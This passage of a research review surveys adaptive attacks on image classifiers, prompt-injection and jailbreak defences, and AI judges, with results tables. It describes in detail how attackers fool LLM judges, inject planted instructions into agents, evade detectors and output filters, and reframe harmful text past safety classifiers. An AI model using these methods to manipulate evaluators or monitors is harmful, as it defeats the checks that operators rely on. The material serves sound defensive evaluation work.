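The attack targeted each wrong class in turn, using an objective that still has a useful gradient when the classifier is very confident. Robust accuracy fell below 0.5%. The defence had only stopped attacks using one objective from finding the errors, without removing them. Dividing all the scores by a large constant is a simpler attack and had broken an earlier defence with similarly extreme scores, but here it reduced accuracy only from 24% to 18%.

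Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, offer a more general objective:

$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct class scores 0 and the next two score −200 and −210, the result is about −0.95. Dividing every score by 100 gives the same result, so the size of the scores cannot flatten this objective. Against the same defence, Croce and Hein's version of PGD left accuracy at 89.48% with cross-entropy and 0.49% with the new objective.

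### AutoAttack and its limits

Croce and Hein included this objective in AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other using the new objective. The third looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and the fourth uses random search without gradients. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. The settings are fixed, so developers cannot weaken the test by choosing them badly.

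Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 classifiers that did not use randomness. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the developers had reported, and for 13 it was lower by more than 10 percentage points. A tester can therefore expose many false claims with a good fixed set of attacks, without knowing anything about the defence. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test.

AutoAttack still missed errors that tailored attacks found, for example in the defence that keeps only the strongest activations. Tiny changes to an image alter which activations survive, so the loss forms a series of small plateaus, and its gradient gives little information about the loss beyond the nearest edge. AutoAttack left this defence with 18.5% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues estimated the overall slope of the loss from 20,000 random points around each image, and reduced the accuracy of a version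 of the defence to 0.16%.

AutoAttack also cannot be applied directly to many defences that detect and reject inputs. Tramèr and colleagues object more broadly that, for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. A developer who keeps adjusting a defence until it passes AutoAttack may end up with such a weak defence.

### Why adversarial training lasted longer

Adversarial training teaches a model to classify adversarial examples correctly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated it as a contest between the model's weights $\theta$ and an attacker who chooses a change $\delta$:

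$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta, y; \theta)\Big]$$

PGD alters images so that the current model misclassifies them, training updates the weights so that the model classifies them correctly, and PGD then generates new attacks against the updated model.

A stored adversarial example shows only where an earlier model failed. Carlini and Wagner tested an MNIST model that had been retrained on stored examples to detect attacks. It caught 98.5% of new adversarial examples made against the old model. When they ran the same attack against the retrained model, the attack succeeded every time and had to change the image only about 10% more.

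*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* makes a similar comparison on CIFAR-10. A model trained partly on stored attacks kept 16% accuracy under attack, while the method of Mądry and colleagues kept more than 70% under the same limit. The comparison is imperfect because the weaker method also trained on fresh attacks, though only one-step ones.

Training a classifier against attacks helps only if the attacks are strong. One defence combined adversarial training with a new way of encoding pixels, and its developers reported 80% accuracy under attack. Their attack had worked poorly against the encoding, both in training and in the test. A better attack reduced accuracy to 30%, below what adversarial training achieved without the encoding.

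The model trained by Mądry and colleagues held up much better. AutoAttack lowered its robust accuracy from 47% to 44%, while eight other models lost more than 30 points. Still, its accuracy fell from 87% without an attack to 44% under AutoAttack, and a standard classifier reaches about 95% without an attack. Training against one kind of small change gives only limited protection against others. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, consider even this narrow problem largely unsolved.

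### Applying these lessons to language-model evaluators

Many of the checks also work for language-model evaluators. Testers can see whether more attempts keep raising the success rate, whether the attack works with the defence removed, and whether the attack's objective matches what the attacker wants. Other parts of the method depend on properties of images that text lacks.

According to Rando and colleagues, gradient searches over text are often little better than random search because text is discrete, and people still find stronger attacks than automated methods do. It is therefore normal for a gradient-free attack to beat a gradient-based one on text, although the same result on images is a warning sign. Weak automated search also makes it hard to run strong attacks during training. They list training on known successful attacks among the usual defences for language models, which is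 similar to training image classifiers on stored examples.

The limit on pixel changes also kept the correct label the same. Essay writers face no such limit and can rewrite the whole essay, so a higher mark may mean only that the essay has improved. Rando and colleagues discuss a different problem, attempts to make a model produce harmful content. No input should lead to that output, so they see no meaningful way to limit the attacker's changes. Evaluators are closer to image classifiers, because changing the input can change the correct output. Replacing a weak essay with a good one should raise the mark, just as replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog should change the label, so neither counts as an attack.

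Success is also harder to define. An image test compares the output with a known label, whereas researchers often use another language model to judge whether an attack on a chatbot produced something harmful. That model can make mistakes or be vulnerable to attack itself. If the defence is a similar model, both may miss the same attacks, and the defence will look nearly perfect. Companies also update their models without notice, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a test.

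For these reasons, Rando and colleagues argue that security problems in language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the image problems were, and that another decade of work may bring no meaningful progress. Their argument applies less to evaluators whose errors are easy to recognize. For example, a verifier that accepts a blank answer has plainly failed, and confirming this doesn't require a second model. But when a judge raises an essay's mark from 6 to 7 after a rewrite, it is still hard to tell whether the essay improved or the judge was fooled.

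## What happened when language-model defences met adaptive attackers?

Developers of language-model defences repeated many mistakes that researchers had already made with image classifiers. Some tested their defences only on published lists of attacks. Others ran a general-purpose attack on a small budget without adapting it to the defence. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve of these defences with more effort and broke every one, fully or substantially.

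Some of the twelve defences aim to stop prompt injection, mostly against AI agents. Others aim to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse. None protects an evaluator, so the results apply to judges only where the attacks and defences work in similar ways.

### How the attacks search

Every attack in the study repeats four steps. The attacker proposes some texts, scores them by trying them on the defended system, selects the most promising and updates its method for producing the next batch. Nasr and colleagues ran four versions of this loop.

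The gradient version, GCG, uses the model's gradients to choose which tokens to replace. Nasr and colleagues used it against only one defence because they consider gradient-based methods unreliable for text.

In the reinforcement-learning version, a language model writes an attack, reads the target's reply and a score, and tries again for five rounds. It runs 32 of these sessions for each item, and training then adjusts the model's weights to favour the attempts that scored well. The attacker also reads the part of the defence's paper that explains the method.

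This kind of training can stall against a strong defence because the attacker's attempts become alike before one succeeds. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) counters this by keeping the attempts varied for longer and giving extra weight to the rare successes. Leading defences were vulnerable to this method in tests on 13 benchmarks, but it stalled in most of the *RAISED* tests described earlier.

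In the search version, a language model rewrites earlier attempts into eight new candidates at a time, with a limit of 800 queries per scenario. With only success or failure as feedback, the search would be little better than random guessing, so a separate critic model reads the target's output and scores each attempt from 1 to 10. The program keeps a varied pool of good attempts, so it can switch to another approach when one stops improving.

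In the human version, people write the attacks, watch how the system responds and revise them.

### Results for the twelve defences

Nasr and colleagues tested eight of the defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent encounters planted instructions while doing office tasks. The table compares the success rates of fixed attacks with those of the adaptive search. The figures for the four detectors come from tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, and those for MELON from tests with Llama-3.3-70B.

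| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Uses delimiters to separate trusted from untrusted text | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injections | 2% | 96% |
| Protect AI | Detects injections with a small classifier | 15% | 90% |
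| PromptGuard | Detects injections with a small classifier | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | Detects injections with a small classifier | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | Detects injections with Google's proprietary filter | 28% | 90% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 23% | 76% without details of the defence, 95% with them |

The other four defences did no better. RPO adds a prompt that its developers optimised against known jailbreaks, and the reinforcement-learning attack beat it 98% of the time. The same attack succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, which train the model on examples of attacks. Data Sentinel asks a second model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text, and flags the text if that model doesn't repeat the word. The attacks passed this check every time and still made the target model do a different task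 with more than 80% accuracy.

Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original test, so the benchmarks and goals differ. They warn that these figures are not necessarily comparable across defences.

Many of the attacks worked by giving the model a plausible reason to comply. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request, on the assumption that untrusted text distracts the model from it. One successful attack presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before fulfilling that request, so repeating the request did not help. Attacks on StruQ imitated messages from the system's operator. Detectors missed attacks that looked like ordinary workplace notes, and a detector strict enough to catch them would also flag many harmless texts.

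Some of the low success rates for static attacks are due more to the underlying model than to the defence, as in Ma and colleagues' tests on Claude Haiku 4.5. Spotlighting's 1% came from a test on MetaSecAlign, where the static attack succeeded only 5% of the time even without Spotlighting. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting reduced the rate only from 30% to 28%. The static attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no added defence, yet the adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time. *Learning to Inject* (2026) likewise found that template attacks on the 70B version of MetaSecAlign had success rates at or near 0%, although Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded against that model 96% of the time.

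A few defences made the adaptive search less successful. On GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting cut its success from 75% to 47%, and PIGuard cut it to 49%. Nasr and colleagues predict that a larger budget would overcome this resistance. PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed, from 74% to 39% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Protect AI's detector caused the same fall, and the search still succeeded against it 90% of the time.

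Nasr and colleagues left out an important type of defence that fixes an agent's plan before the agent reads any untrusted text. Planted text cannot add an action to such a plan, so most of the attacks they chose would certainly have failed. These defences suit only some tasks, because an agent often has to read something before it can decide what to do. The study is therefore strong evidence against defences that rely on a model to recognise or resist malicious text, but it provides little evidence about those that restrict the model's actions in advance.

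### People and automated attackers

More than 500 people entered Nasr and colleagues' contest, which offered $20,000 in prizes. In each challenge, they wrote text for an AI agent to read, watched its reasoning and actions, and learned whether the attack had worked. The organisers did not tell them which model they faced or whether it had a defence, but the participants still broke every challenge.

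The comparison mentioned earlier covers the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted. The people collectively succeeded on all of them, and the search succeeded on 69%. The comparison favours the people because many of them tried each scenario independently, while the search ran only once. Only three participants attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the search beat the other two, so it was about as good as a strong individual.

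Most individual submissions failed. In the MELON challenge, no more than 2.4% of submissions succeeded against any of the six models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 3% of attempts succeeded in the later public competition that CAISI analysed, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

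### Longer tests in 2026

In the latest version of their paper, Jain and colleagues report slightly lower success rates for their 21 scenarios. The rates were 7.9% to 16.8% within 15 rounds, depending on the target, and still no more than 1% in the first round.

Jain and colleagues tested whether repetition alone could explain the rise by giving two kinds of attacker the same number of attempts, 15, on three scenarios. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the target's replies won 13 of 36 contests, while those that could not won none. At least in those scenarios, the attackers succeeded because they learned from feedback.

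In another experiment, attacks succeeded less often against a target that remembered earlier rounds (31%) than against one that treated every attempt as new (57%). AI judges often assess each submission separately, so an operator who keeps no record of resubmissions loses this protection.

Results also varied with the attacker. Attacks by Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 14% to 21% of the time, and those by GPT-5.4 succeeded 3% to 7% of the time. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful attacks, the attacks worked 67% of the time on the model they had originally beaten and 12% of the time on the others. Testing a model with attacks that worked on a different one can therefore make it look much safer than it is.

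Newer models are still vulnerable to attackers with large query budgets. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026), Gemini 4 Argon was both the strongest attacker and the most robust target. As a target, it resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could make 150 queries, but only 66% at the full budget.

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (April 2026), Deep, Emmons and colleagues put three secrets in a chatbot's instructions and had another model try to extract them. The attacker made ten attempts per round for up to 500 rounds. After each round, it revised its best attempts, analysed the chatbot's responses and tried some new approaches. In one case, the chatbot refused requests that used a particular term, so the attacker switched to a synonym.

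They tested nine configurations, including one with no defence and one with every defence combined. After 25 rounds, none of the defences had suffered a near-complete leak. Over longer runs, five of them did:

| Defence | Round of near-complete leak |
|---|---|
| Filters on incoming messages | 39 |
| Written security rules | 49 |
| Delimiters around user input | 84 |
| Ranking the operator's instructions above the user's | 247 |
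| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |

The leaks came suddenly, after many rounds in which the attacker extracted little or nothing. A test of 200 rounds would have missed the last two leaks. Nasr and colleagues saw a similarly sudden change when they attacked Data Sentinel. The defence rejected all the early attempts, but the attacker then found a few partial successes and quickly improved on them.

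Only the configurations with an output filter leaked nothing, in a total of 15,000 attacks. The filter is ordinary code that blocks any reply containing text from the chatbot's instructions. The test also looked for leaks by exact match, so an encoded secret could get past both the filter and the scoring, as Deep and colleagues acknowledge. The attacker used the same score as feedback, so it would have treated a successful encoded leak as a failure. The result is good evidence that the filter blocks exact copies of the secrets, but only weak evidence that it keeps them secret.

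The other defences also worked better together than the main result suggests. When Deep and colleagues combined them without the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the worst leak scored only 0.10. Leaking a single secret would have scored 0.30, so the attacks extracted only the chatbot's name or fragments of its instructions. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing, and the paper recommends its services.

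### Defences that lost little, and who attacked them

Some defences appear to hold up much better. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, July 2026) described one that blocked 94% of injections in a fixed test and 87% in an adaptive one.

The defence has two parts. A monitor written in ordinary code chooses the task and authorises actions, using only trusted inputs. Separately, the model rewrites each untrusted text as plain facts, leaving out any commands, and receives labels showing how far to trust each source. Shkolnikov proved that untrusted text cannot change the task or authorise an action, by checking 8,729 combinations of inputs and showing that the result extends to longer ones. No attack in the adaptive test broke this guarantee. The guarantee does not cover the wording of the answer, which the 94% and 87% figures measure. In one failure, the model followed a planted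 instruction and answered a request for a summary with a haiku.

The fall from 94% to 87% means attack success roughly doubled, from 6% to 13%. The adaptive test was small, with 30 scenarios for each type of attacker and a budget of ten, and the 95% confidence interval for the 87% runs from 70% to 95%. Shkolnikov designed both the defence and the attacks, but the attacks were not obviously weak, since a different model wrote them and one attacker worked with a reconstructed copy of part of the defence. Still, Shkolnikov treats the result as preliminary and invites others to attack the system.

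The result for another defence depended on document length. *MINE* (Phan, Pham and Nguyen, 2026) presents a filter for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. The filter keeps the passages most closely related to the question and to one another, so it usually drops an off-topic instruction. With Llama-3.1-70B, fixed attacks succeeded on average 0.55% of the time in short documents and 0.43% in long ones.

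Phan and colleagues then designed an attack using full knowledge of the filter and its settings. It plants two passages on the document's topic, one near the start and one near the end. The attack succeeded 4.76% of the time in short documents and 23.20% in long ones. Testing only short documents would have suggested that the attack barely weakened the defence.

Developers are well placed to find weaknesses in their own defences, and Nasr and colleagues recommend that they try. But if they missed a weakness when designing the defence, they may miss it again when designing the attack, and they have little reason to keep searching after a good result. A small loss in performance under attack is more convincing when an independent team has had the details of the defence, a large budget and a reward for breaking it.

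### Why rules outside the model help judges less

The firmest guarantee in these studies comes from code that limits what untrusted text can affect. If $I$ is the operator's instruction and $x$ is the untrusted text, Shkolnikov's monitor authorises an action $a$ from the trusted input alone:

$$a = g(I)$$

No change to $x$ can change $a$. But a judge's verdict, $v = J(I \oplus x)$, has to depend on $x$, because a judge that gave every submission the same mark would be useless. The attacker is therefore trying to influence an output that the submission is supposed to influence.

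Fixing the plan in advance has the same limitation. If a judge's plan is to read an essay, apply the criteria and print a mark, an attack can change the mark without changing any of those steps.

Output filters work when a particular output is always wrong. A chatbot should never reveal a password, whatever the user writes, so code can look for the password and block it. But whether a mark of 10 out of 10 is wrong depends on the essay, so a filter that checks only the mark can't catch the error. The filter would have to assess the essay as well, and an attacker could then try to fool it too.

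Code outside the judge can still reject marks outside the permitted range, stop one submission from changing another's mark, and prevent the judge from sending emails or editing records. If a program can check an answer exactly, it can replace the judge for that part of the assessment. None of these measures stops a weak essay from getting an undeserved mark within the permitted range.

Cleaning the submission before judging it helps against some attacks. The rewriting step in Shkolnikov's defence could remove an instruction to award full marks, but a false claim in the essay might survive as a "fact". Rewriting would also erase the style that a judge may need to assess. A relevance filter like Phan and colleagues' could delete off-topic passages that should lose the essay marks.

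One of Jain and colleagues' scenarios has this problem. The target decides whether to accept a scientific paper, and the attacker writes the authors' reply to the reviewers. In one successful attack, the reply contained a forged update to a reviewer's score. In a larger follow-up with 60 contests per model, attacks in this scenario succeeded 26 times against Gemini 2.5 Pro, once against GPT-5.4 and never against Claude Opus 4.6.

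Jain and colleagues then added a paragraph telling the target to trust earlier material over later additions that contradict it. In a separate experiment across the three models, this reduced successful attacks on the scenario from 13 of 45 to none. But a judge following the same rule might also ignore a genuine correction in the authors' reply, so operators who add such a rule should also check its effect on honest submissions.

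Judges may also give attackers better feedback than agents do. Nasr and colleagues needed a critic model to guide the search by scoring failed attempts from 1 to 10, but a judge that returns marks already provides such scores. The attacker's goal can be easier too, since raising a mark from 6 to 7 may be enough, whereas an attack on an agent usually has to trigger one particular action. Success rates measured on agents may therefore understate how easily an adaptive attacker can influence a judge.

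## How much do adaptive attacks change the verdicts of AI judges?

Adaptive attacks have had success rates ranging from slightly below to 95 percentage points above that of the best fixed attack on the same judge. The largest gains came where the fixed attack almost always failed and the adaptive attack had access to the judge's probabilities or weights. But in one large comparison, a fixed template outperformed every adaptive attack.

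### Universal phrases and optimised injections

Early attacks on language-model judges, in 2024, used universal phrases, which are short strings of words that raise the score of almost any text they follow. The attacker builds the phrase on a model whose probabilities they can see, adding whichever word most increases the chance of a high score. They can use the phrase on a judge they have never queried, so for that judge it is a static attack. *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* notes that judges are more vulnerable when they score single texts than when they compare two.

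Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimization-based Prompt Injection Attack to LLM-as-a-Judge*, optimised the added text for a particular question and judge. Their attack, JudgeDeceiver, tries to make the judge choose the attacker's answer as the best. The attacker knows the question and the judge's prompt but not the competing answers, so GPT-3.5 writes some stand-ins. A gradient search then looks for a string of 20 tokens, $\delta$, that makes the judge prefer the attacker's answer wherever it appears in the list. The search minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

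$$\mathcal{L}(\delta) = -\alpha \log P(V \mid c, \delta) \;-\; \beta \log P(o \mid c, \delta) \;+\; \lambda \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log P(\delta_j \mid \delta_1,\dots,\delta_{j-1})\Big)$$

Here $c$ is the rest of the judge's input, and $n$ is the number of tokens in $\delta$. The first term makes the judge more likely to write a whole sentence $V$, such as one saying that output B is better. The second makes it more likely to write the single token $o$ that decides the verdict, which in this example is the letter B. The third is the perplexity of the added text, which is high when a language model assigns the text low probability. Some filters reject high-perplexity text because optimised strings often look like gibberish, so this term makes the attack partly defence-aware.

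In a test on one question, the full attack succeeded 97% of the time. Success fell to 87% without the first term and 84% without the second. Removing the third term, which makes the text look more natural, raised success only to 98%.

Shi and colleagues tested two small judges, Mistral-7B and OpenChat-3.5, on 20 questions. JudgeDeceiver succeeded 88% to 93% of the time. A handwritten sentence praising the answer succeeded about 20% of the time against Mistral and 10% against OpenChat. GCG, the general gradient search described earlier, reached about 40% and 30%.

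The difference was even larger when the attacker's answer had to win in both orders. On one set of questions, GCG's success rate against Mistral fell from 38% to 8.6%, while JudgeDeceiver still succeeded at least 79% of the time on every set. The comparison with fixed attacks is weaker evidence, because it uses only one handwritten sentence.

### A model that always gives the same answer

AlpacaEval 2.0 is a leaderboard on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a reference model. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested it with a "null model", a program that responds to every instruction with the same irrelevant text, which a human judge would never prefer.

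The first attempts, texts that argued for their own quality or told the judge which model to choose, won less than 1% of comparisons. The next text imitated the layout of the judge's prompt. It appears to end the real comparison and start a new one in which both answers are empty. In the usual order of presentation, GPT-4 tends to choose the first empty answer, which carries the null model's label. This fixed text achieved a win rate of 76.8% after the leaderboard's correction for answer length.

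The final attack added a prefix and improved it by random search. The search changed some tokens, checked the probability that the judge would choose the null model, and kept the best version. It used ten public instructions, without access to the leaderboard's own. The win rate rose to 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified genuine model on the leaderboard.

The search mattered much more when Llama-3 models were the judges:

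| Judge | Fixed text | Same text with searched prefix |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76.8% | 86.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.9% | 95.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.4% | 95.1% |

A tester who tried only the fixed text would have concluded that Llama-3-70B was almost immune and GPT-4 was highly vulnerable. With the search, Llama-3-70B did worse than GPT-4. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the fake layout misleads the Llama models less easily because they follow instructions less well. The search also had a limit of 8,192 steps against the Llama judges and 384 against GPT-4.

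Keeping the exact prompt secret did not help much. Zheng and colleagues optimised the attack on four paraphrases of the judge's prompt, and it still achieved a win rate of 92.1% on the original prompt with Llama-3-8B as the judge. A perplexity filter set loosely enough to accept every answer from the reference model also failed to catch the fixed text.

### A fixed template that beat the searches

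Li and colleagues compared eight fixed attacks with seven based on search. Six of the fixed attacks insert a template into a bad answer:

- a plain instruction to the judge
- escape characters that imitate a break in the text
- an order to ignore earlier context
- a false sign that the judging task is already complete
- invented reasoning in favour of the answer
- a combination of these methods

The other two submit an empty answer or repeat the bad answer 128 times.

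The AdvEval, PAIR and TAP searches revise text using the judge's output, and Zheng and colleagues' random search uses output probabilities. GCG and AutoDAN optimise text with full access to a model, and the last search builds a universal phrase. Some of these searches ran on a different model from the judge under attack, so their success depended on whether the text transferred to the judge.

The combined template worked best against all four judges in the main test, which used machine translation. When the judge marked a single translation, the attack raised the mark by some amount 94.55% of the time. When the judge compared the translation with a good reference translation, it failed to prefer the reference 51.06% of the time, though this includes cases that it might have got wrong without an attack.

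The searches that rewrote whole answers using the judge's feedback did best among the seven, but they transferred less well than the template in comparisons. The searches that used gradients or worked through the vocabulary had negative average inflation on all four judges.

These results do not show that adapting is useless. Li and colleagues gave every search a fixed number of steps and say that their results describe attackers with limited computation. A search run on another model also gets no feedback from the target. A real attacker could start from the combined template and so do at least as well as the template alone.

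Small choices in setting up a search can make it look weak. In tests on one question, Shi and colleagues found that JudgeDeceiver succeeded 70% of the time when it started from 20 exclamation marks, 81% when it started from a handwritten sentence, and 97% when it started from the word "correct" repeated 20 times. Zheng and colleagues found that random search improved the text with the fake layout, but an optimised suffix without the layout did not work on GPT-4.

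The failure rate also varied by task. Across three attacks, the four judges failed to prefer the reference 74.0% of the time for summaries of code and 69.6% for summaries of news, but about 30% for reasoning, mathematics and knowledge questions, where a judge has clearer grounds for calling an answer wrong.

### Defences and prompts in the same study

Li and colleagues tested eight defences on machine translation and averaged the results over six language directions. The last column shows how much of the judge's normal behaviour the defence preserved. For the three detectors, this is the share of honest submissions they accepted. For the other defences, it measures how well honest submissions kept their original scores.

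| Defence | Attack success | Change in percentage points | Normal behaviour preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 27.7% | −32.0 | 43.3% |
| Perplexity filter on short passages | 21.7% | −38.1 | 40.0% |
| Detection by a language model | 27.3% | −32.4 | 66.7% |
| Splitting words into unusual tokens | 16.8% | −42.9 | 29.7% |
| Delimiters around the submission | 61.1% | +1.4 | 93.4% |
| Repeating the instruction afterwards | 63.8% | +4.1 | 92.2% |
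| Warning the judge about injections | 61.8% | +2.1 | 93.0% |
| Structured format adapted from StruQ | 59.8% | −6.5 | 84.1% |

The defences that stopped the most attacks also did the most damage to the judging of honest submissions. The first perplexity filter rejected more than half of honest submissions, while the three simple changes to the prompt preserved normal scores but did not make attacks less successful.

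None of these defences was tested against an attack designed to beat it. Such attacks already existed for perplexity filters, since Shi and colleagues had built low perplexity into their objective. An attacker who knows about the filter would therefore probably succeed more often than the table shows.

The wording of the judge's prompt sometimes mattered as much as a defence. Under the fake-completion attack, Mistral-7B failed to prefer the reference 37.5% of the time with a simple prompt and 96.25% with one taken from Arena-Hard, another automatic benchmark. Li and colleagues then replaced parts of the Arena-Hard prompt one at a time to find a more robust version, which lowered Mistral's failure rate to 14.17%. But on OpenChat-3.5, the model they had used for the search, the new prompt raised the average failure rate over three attacks from 2.1% to 6.1%. They did not report any attacks adapted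 to the new prompt.

Training a model specifically to judge did not make it reliably harder to attack. On average, seven attacks succeeded about 75.5% of the time against models trained this way and 75.6% of the time against general-purpose models.

### A commercial judge

Li and colleagues also attacked PAI-Judge, a commercial service from Alibaba Cloud, and a second version, PAI-Judge Plus. Both score accuracy, fluency, consistency, relevance and helpfulness from 0 to 10 and give an overall mark. The researchers could not see the prompts, models or defences behind them.

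Five fixed attacks and a standard version of PAIR changed the marks only slightly. The researchers then adapted the search to the service by having another language model revise a flawed answer in response to the returned marks. This did not consistently inflate the marks either. But the marks changed sharply when the researchers added long, repetitive and irrelevant text to the optimised answer.

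The effect varied erratically with input length. PAI-Judge's overall mark ranged from about 4 to 8, reaching 8 at 2,000 characters. PAI-Judge Plus's overall mark was about 1 at 1,005 and 1,585 characters, but about 8 at 2,000. An attacker who sees the marks could try several lengths and submit the one that scored highest.

This case study tested one flawed answer, so it cannot give a success rate for the service. It also does not show how much the search contributed, because it does not report adding the same suffix to the original answer. The long suffix might have worked without any optimised text.

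### An evolutionary search on five judges

Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, a doctoral thesis, compares three fixed attacks with an adaptive one on the same five judges. The adaptive attack keeps a population of 50 texts. In each of 20 generations, it tests them on the judge, selects the best, and produces new versions by combining and rewording them. This takes 1,000 queries. The search ranks each text by

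$$\text{fitness} = 0.8 \times \text{attack success} + 0.2 \times \text{similarity to the original text}$$

The second part rewards texts that stay close to the original and so attract less attention. An attack counts as successful if it changes the mark by at least two points or changes the result of a comparison.

| Judge | Best fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 67.7% | 72.3% |
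| Gemma-3-4B | 67.4% | 73.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.1% | 58.2% |
| GPT-4 | 41.2% | 45.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 38.5% | 42.9% |

The adaptive attack beat the best fixed attack on four judges, but by only 4 to 6 percentage points. Each figure has a margin of error of more than 6 points, so no single gain is convincing. On Llama-3.2-3B, a plain instruction did slightly better than the adaptive attack. Against GPT-4, the adaptive attack's success rate was 13.3 points higher than that of the plain instruction alone, a statistically significant difference.

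These experiments first appeared in April 2025 in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, so the models are old. In that paper, when attackers controlled only their own submissions, the adaptive attack succeeded 53.2% of the time on average, compared with 48.6% for the best fixed attack. Attacks on the judge's own instructions succeeded more often.

Maloyan also reports that the adaptive attack succeeded 42.1% of the time against a combination of a perplexity check, an instruction filter and a classifier for suspicious text. But in the earlier paper, 42.1% is the share of attacks that these defences failed to detect. The fixed attacks escaped detection 18.5% to 35.6% of the time. An undetected attack may still fail to change the verdict. If an attack fools the judge 73.8% of the time and independently escapes detection 42.1% of the time, it does both about 31% of the time.

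Committees of judges did better. Against a majority vote of seven models with different architectures, the adaptive attack succeeded 19.3% of the time and the best fixed attack 15.8%. Diversity helped, as the adaptive attack succeeded 47.6% of the time against a committee of three similar models but 39.4% against a mixed committee of three. Maloyan thinks committees probably resist better because an attack tailored to one model only partly transfers to the others. That protection could weaken if the attacker searched for text that fools the majority. A seven-model committee also needs about seven times as much computation as a single judge.

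### Judges of harmful content

The models that decide whether a chatbot's replies are harmful are evaluators too. Both the chatbot's developer and a user trying to get past a safety filter could benefit if such a judge misses some harmful replies.

In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) tested how reliably AI judges recognize harmful text. Gao compared a classifier trained for this task by the makers of HarmBench, a safety benchmark, with three small language models prompted to do it. The fixed attacks left the harmful text unchanged and added one of four harmless frames: a refusal, pleasant remarks, an educational purpose or a fictional setting. Gao counted how often at least one frame changed a correct verdict of "harmful" to "not harmful".

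| Judge | Verdicts changed by at least one frame | Harmful replies tested |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 100% | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0% | 47 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 57.1% | 175 |

The dedicated classifier changed its verdict 3.4% of the time. The refusal alone changed 39% to 88% of the language models' verdicts. The number of replies differs between judges because each test used only replies that the judge had first recognised as harmful. Qwen2.5-3B had missed 94% of the harmful replies before any attack, so its 100% comes from a very small sample.

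Gao then tried two adaptive attacks on the classifier. The first used the classifier's probabilities to choose from a fixed set of frames and succeeded in 1 of 15 cases (6.7%). The second used the classifier's weights to optimise a 20-token suffix and succeeded in 21 of 30 cases (70%, 95% confidence interval 54% to 86%). This second attack tried at most 1,600 candidates per case, less than 1% of the standard GCG budget.

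An attacker gains little by choosing among frames that nearly always fail. The suffix search could generate new text and had full access to the classifier, and the increase from 6.7% to 70% reflects both advantages. An attacker who cannot see the weights may do much worse.

Two people checked 80 of the changed verdicts and, after discussing disagreements, concluded that all 80 replies were still harmful. The refusal misled one reviewer in two cases.

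The same classifier was much weaker against longer additions. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested the classifier and three other safety judges on 100 replies, half of them harmful. Adding a long, harmless answer after each reply raised the share of harmful replies that the classifier missed from 12% to 24%, and an even longer addition raised it to 94%. An attacker could find an effective length by trial and error, without access to the weights. WildGuard, the most accurate judge before the attacks, missed every harmful reply once harmless text was added.

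Even style changes that weren't meant to deceive the judges affected their verdicts. Eiras and colleagues had a language model rewrite the replies as bullet points, news reports or stories, and a person confirmed that this changed almost none of the correct labels. When the replies were rewritten as stories, the share of harmful replies missed rose from 12% to 36% for the HarmBench classifier and from 2% to 12% for WildGuard. Bullet points slightly improved every judge's accuracy. The adaptive attack by Yang and colleagues exploits the same kind of sensitivity to style.

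How often a fixed frame changes a verdict depends on the judge and the topic. In *Style Over Substance* (2026), an educational frame changed 12.3% of one safety judge's correct verdicts but at most 3.5% of any other judge's. Presenting the text as course material changed 10% to 15% of Llama Guard 4's verdicts, depending on which model had written the reply. The rate was 35% for replies about privacy and zero for those about malware and hacking.

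### Comparisons that isolate the effect of adapting

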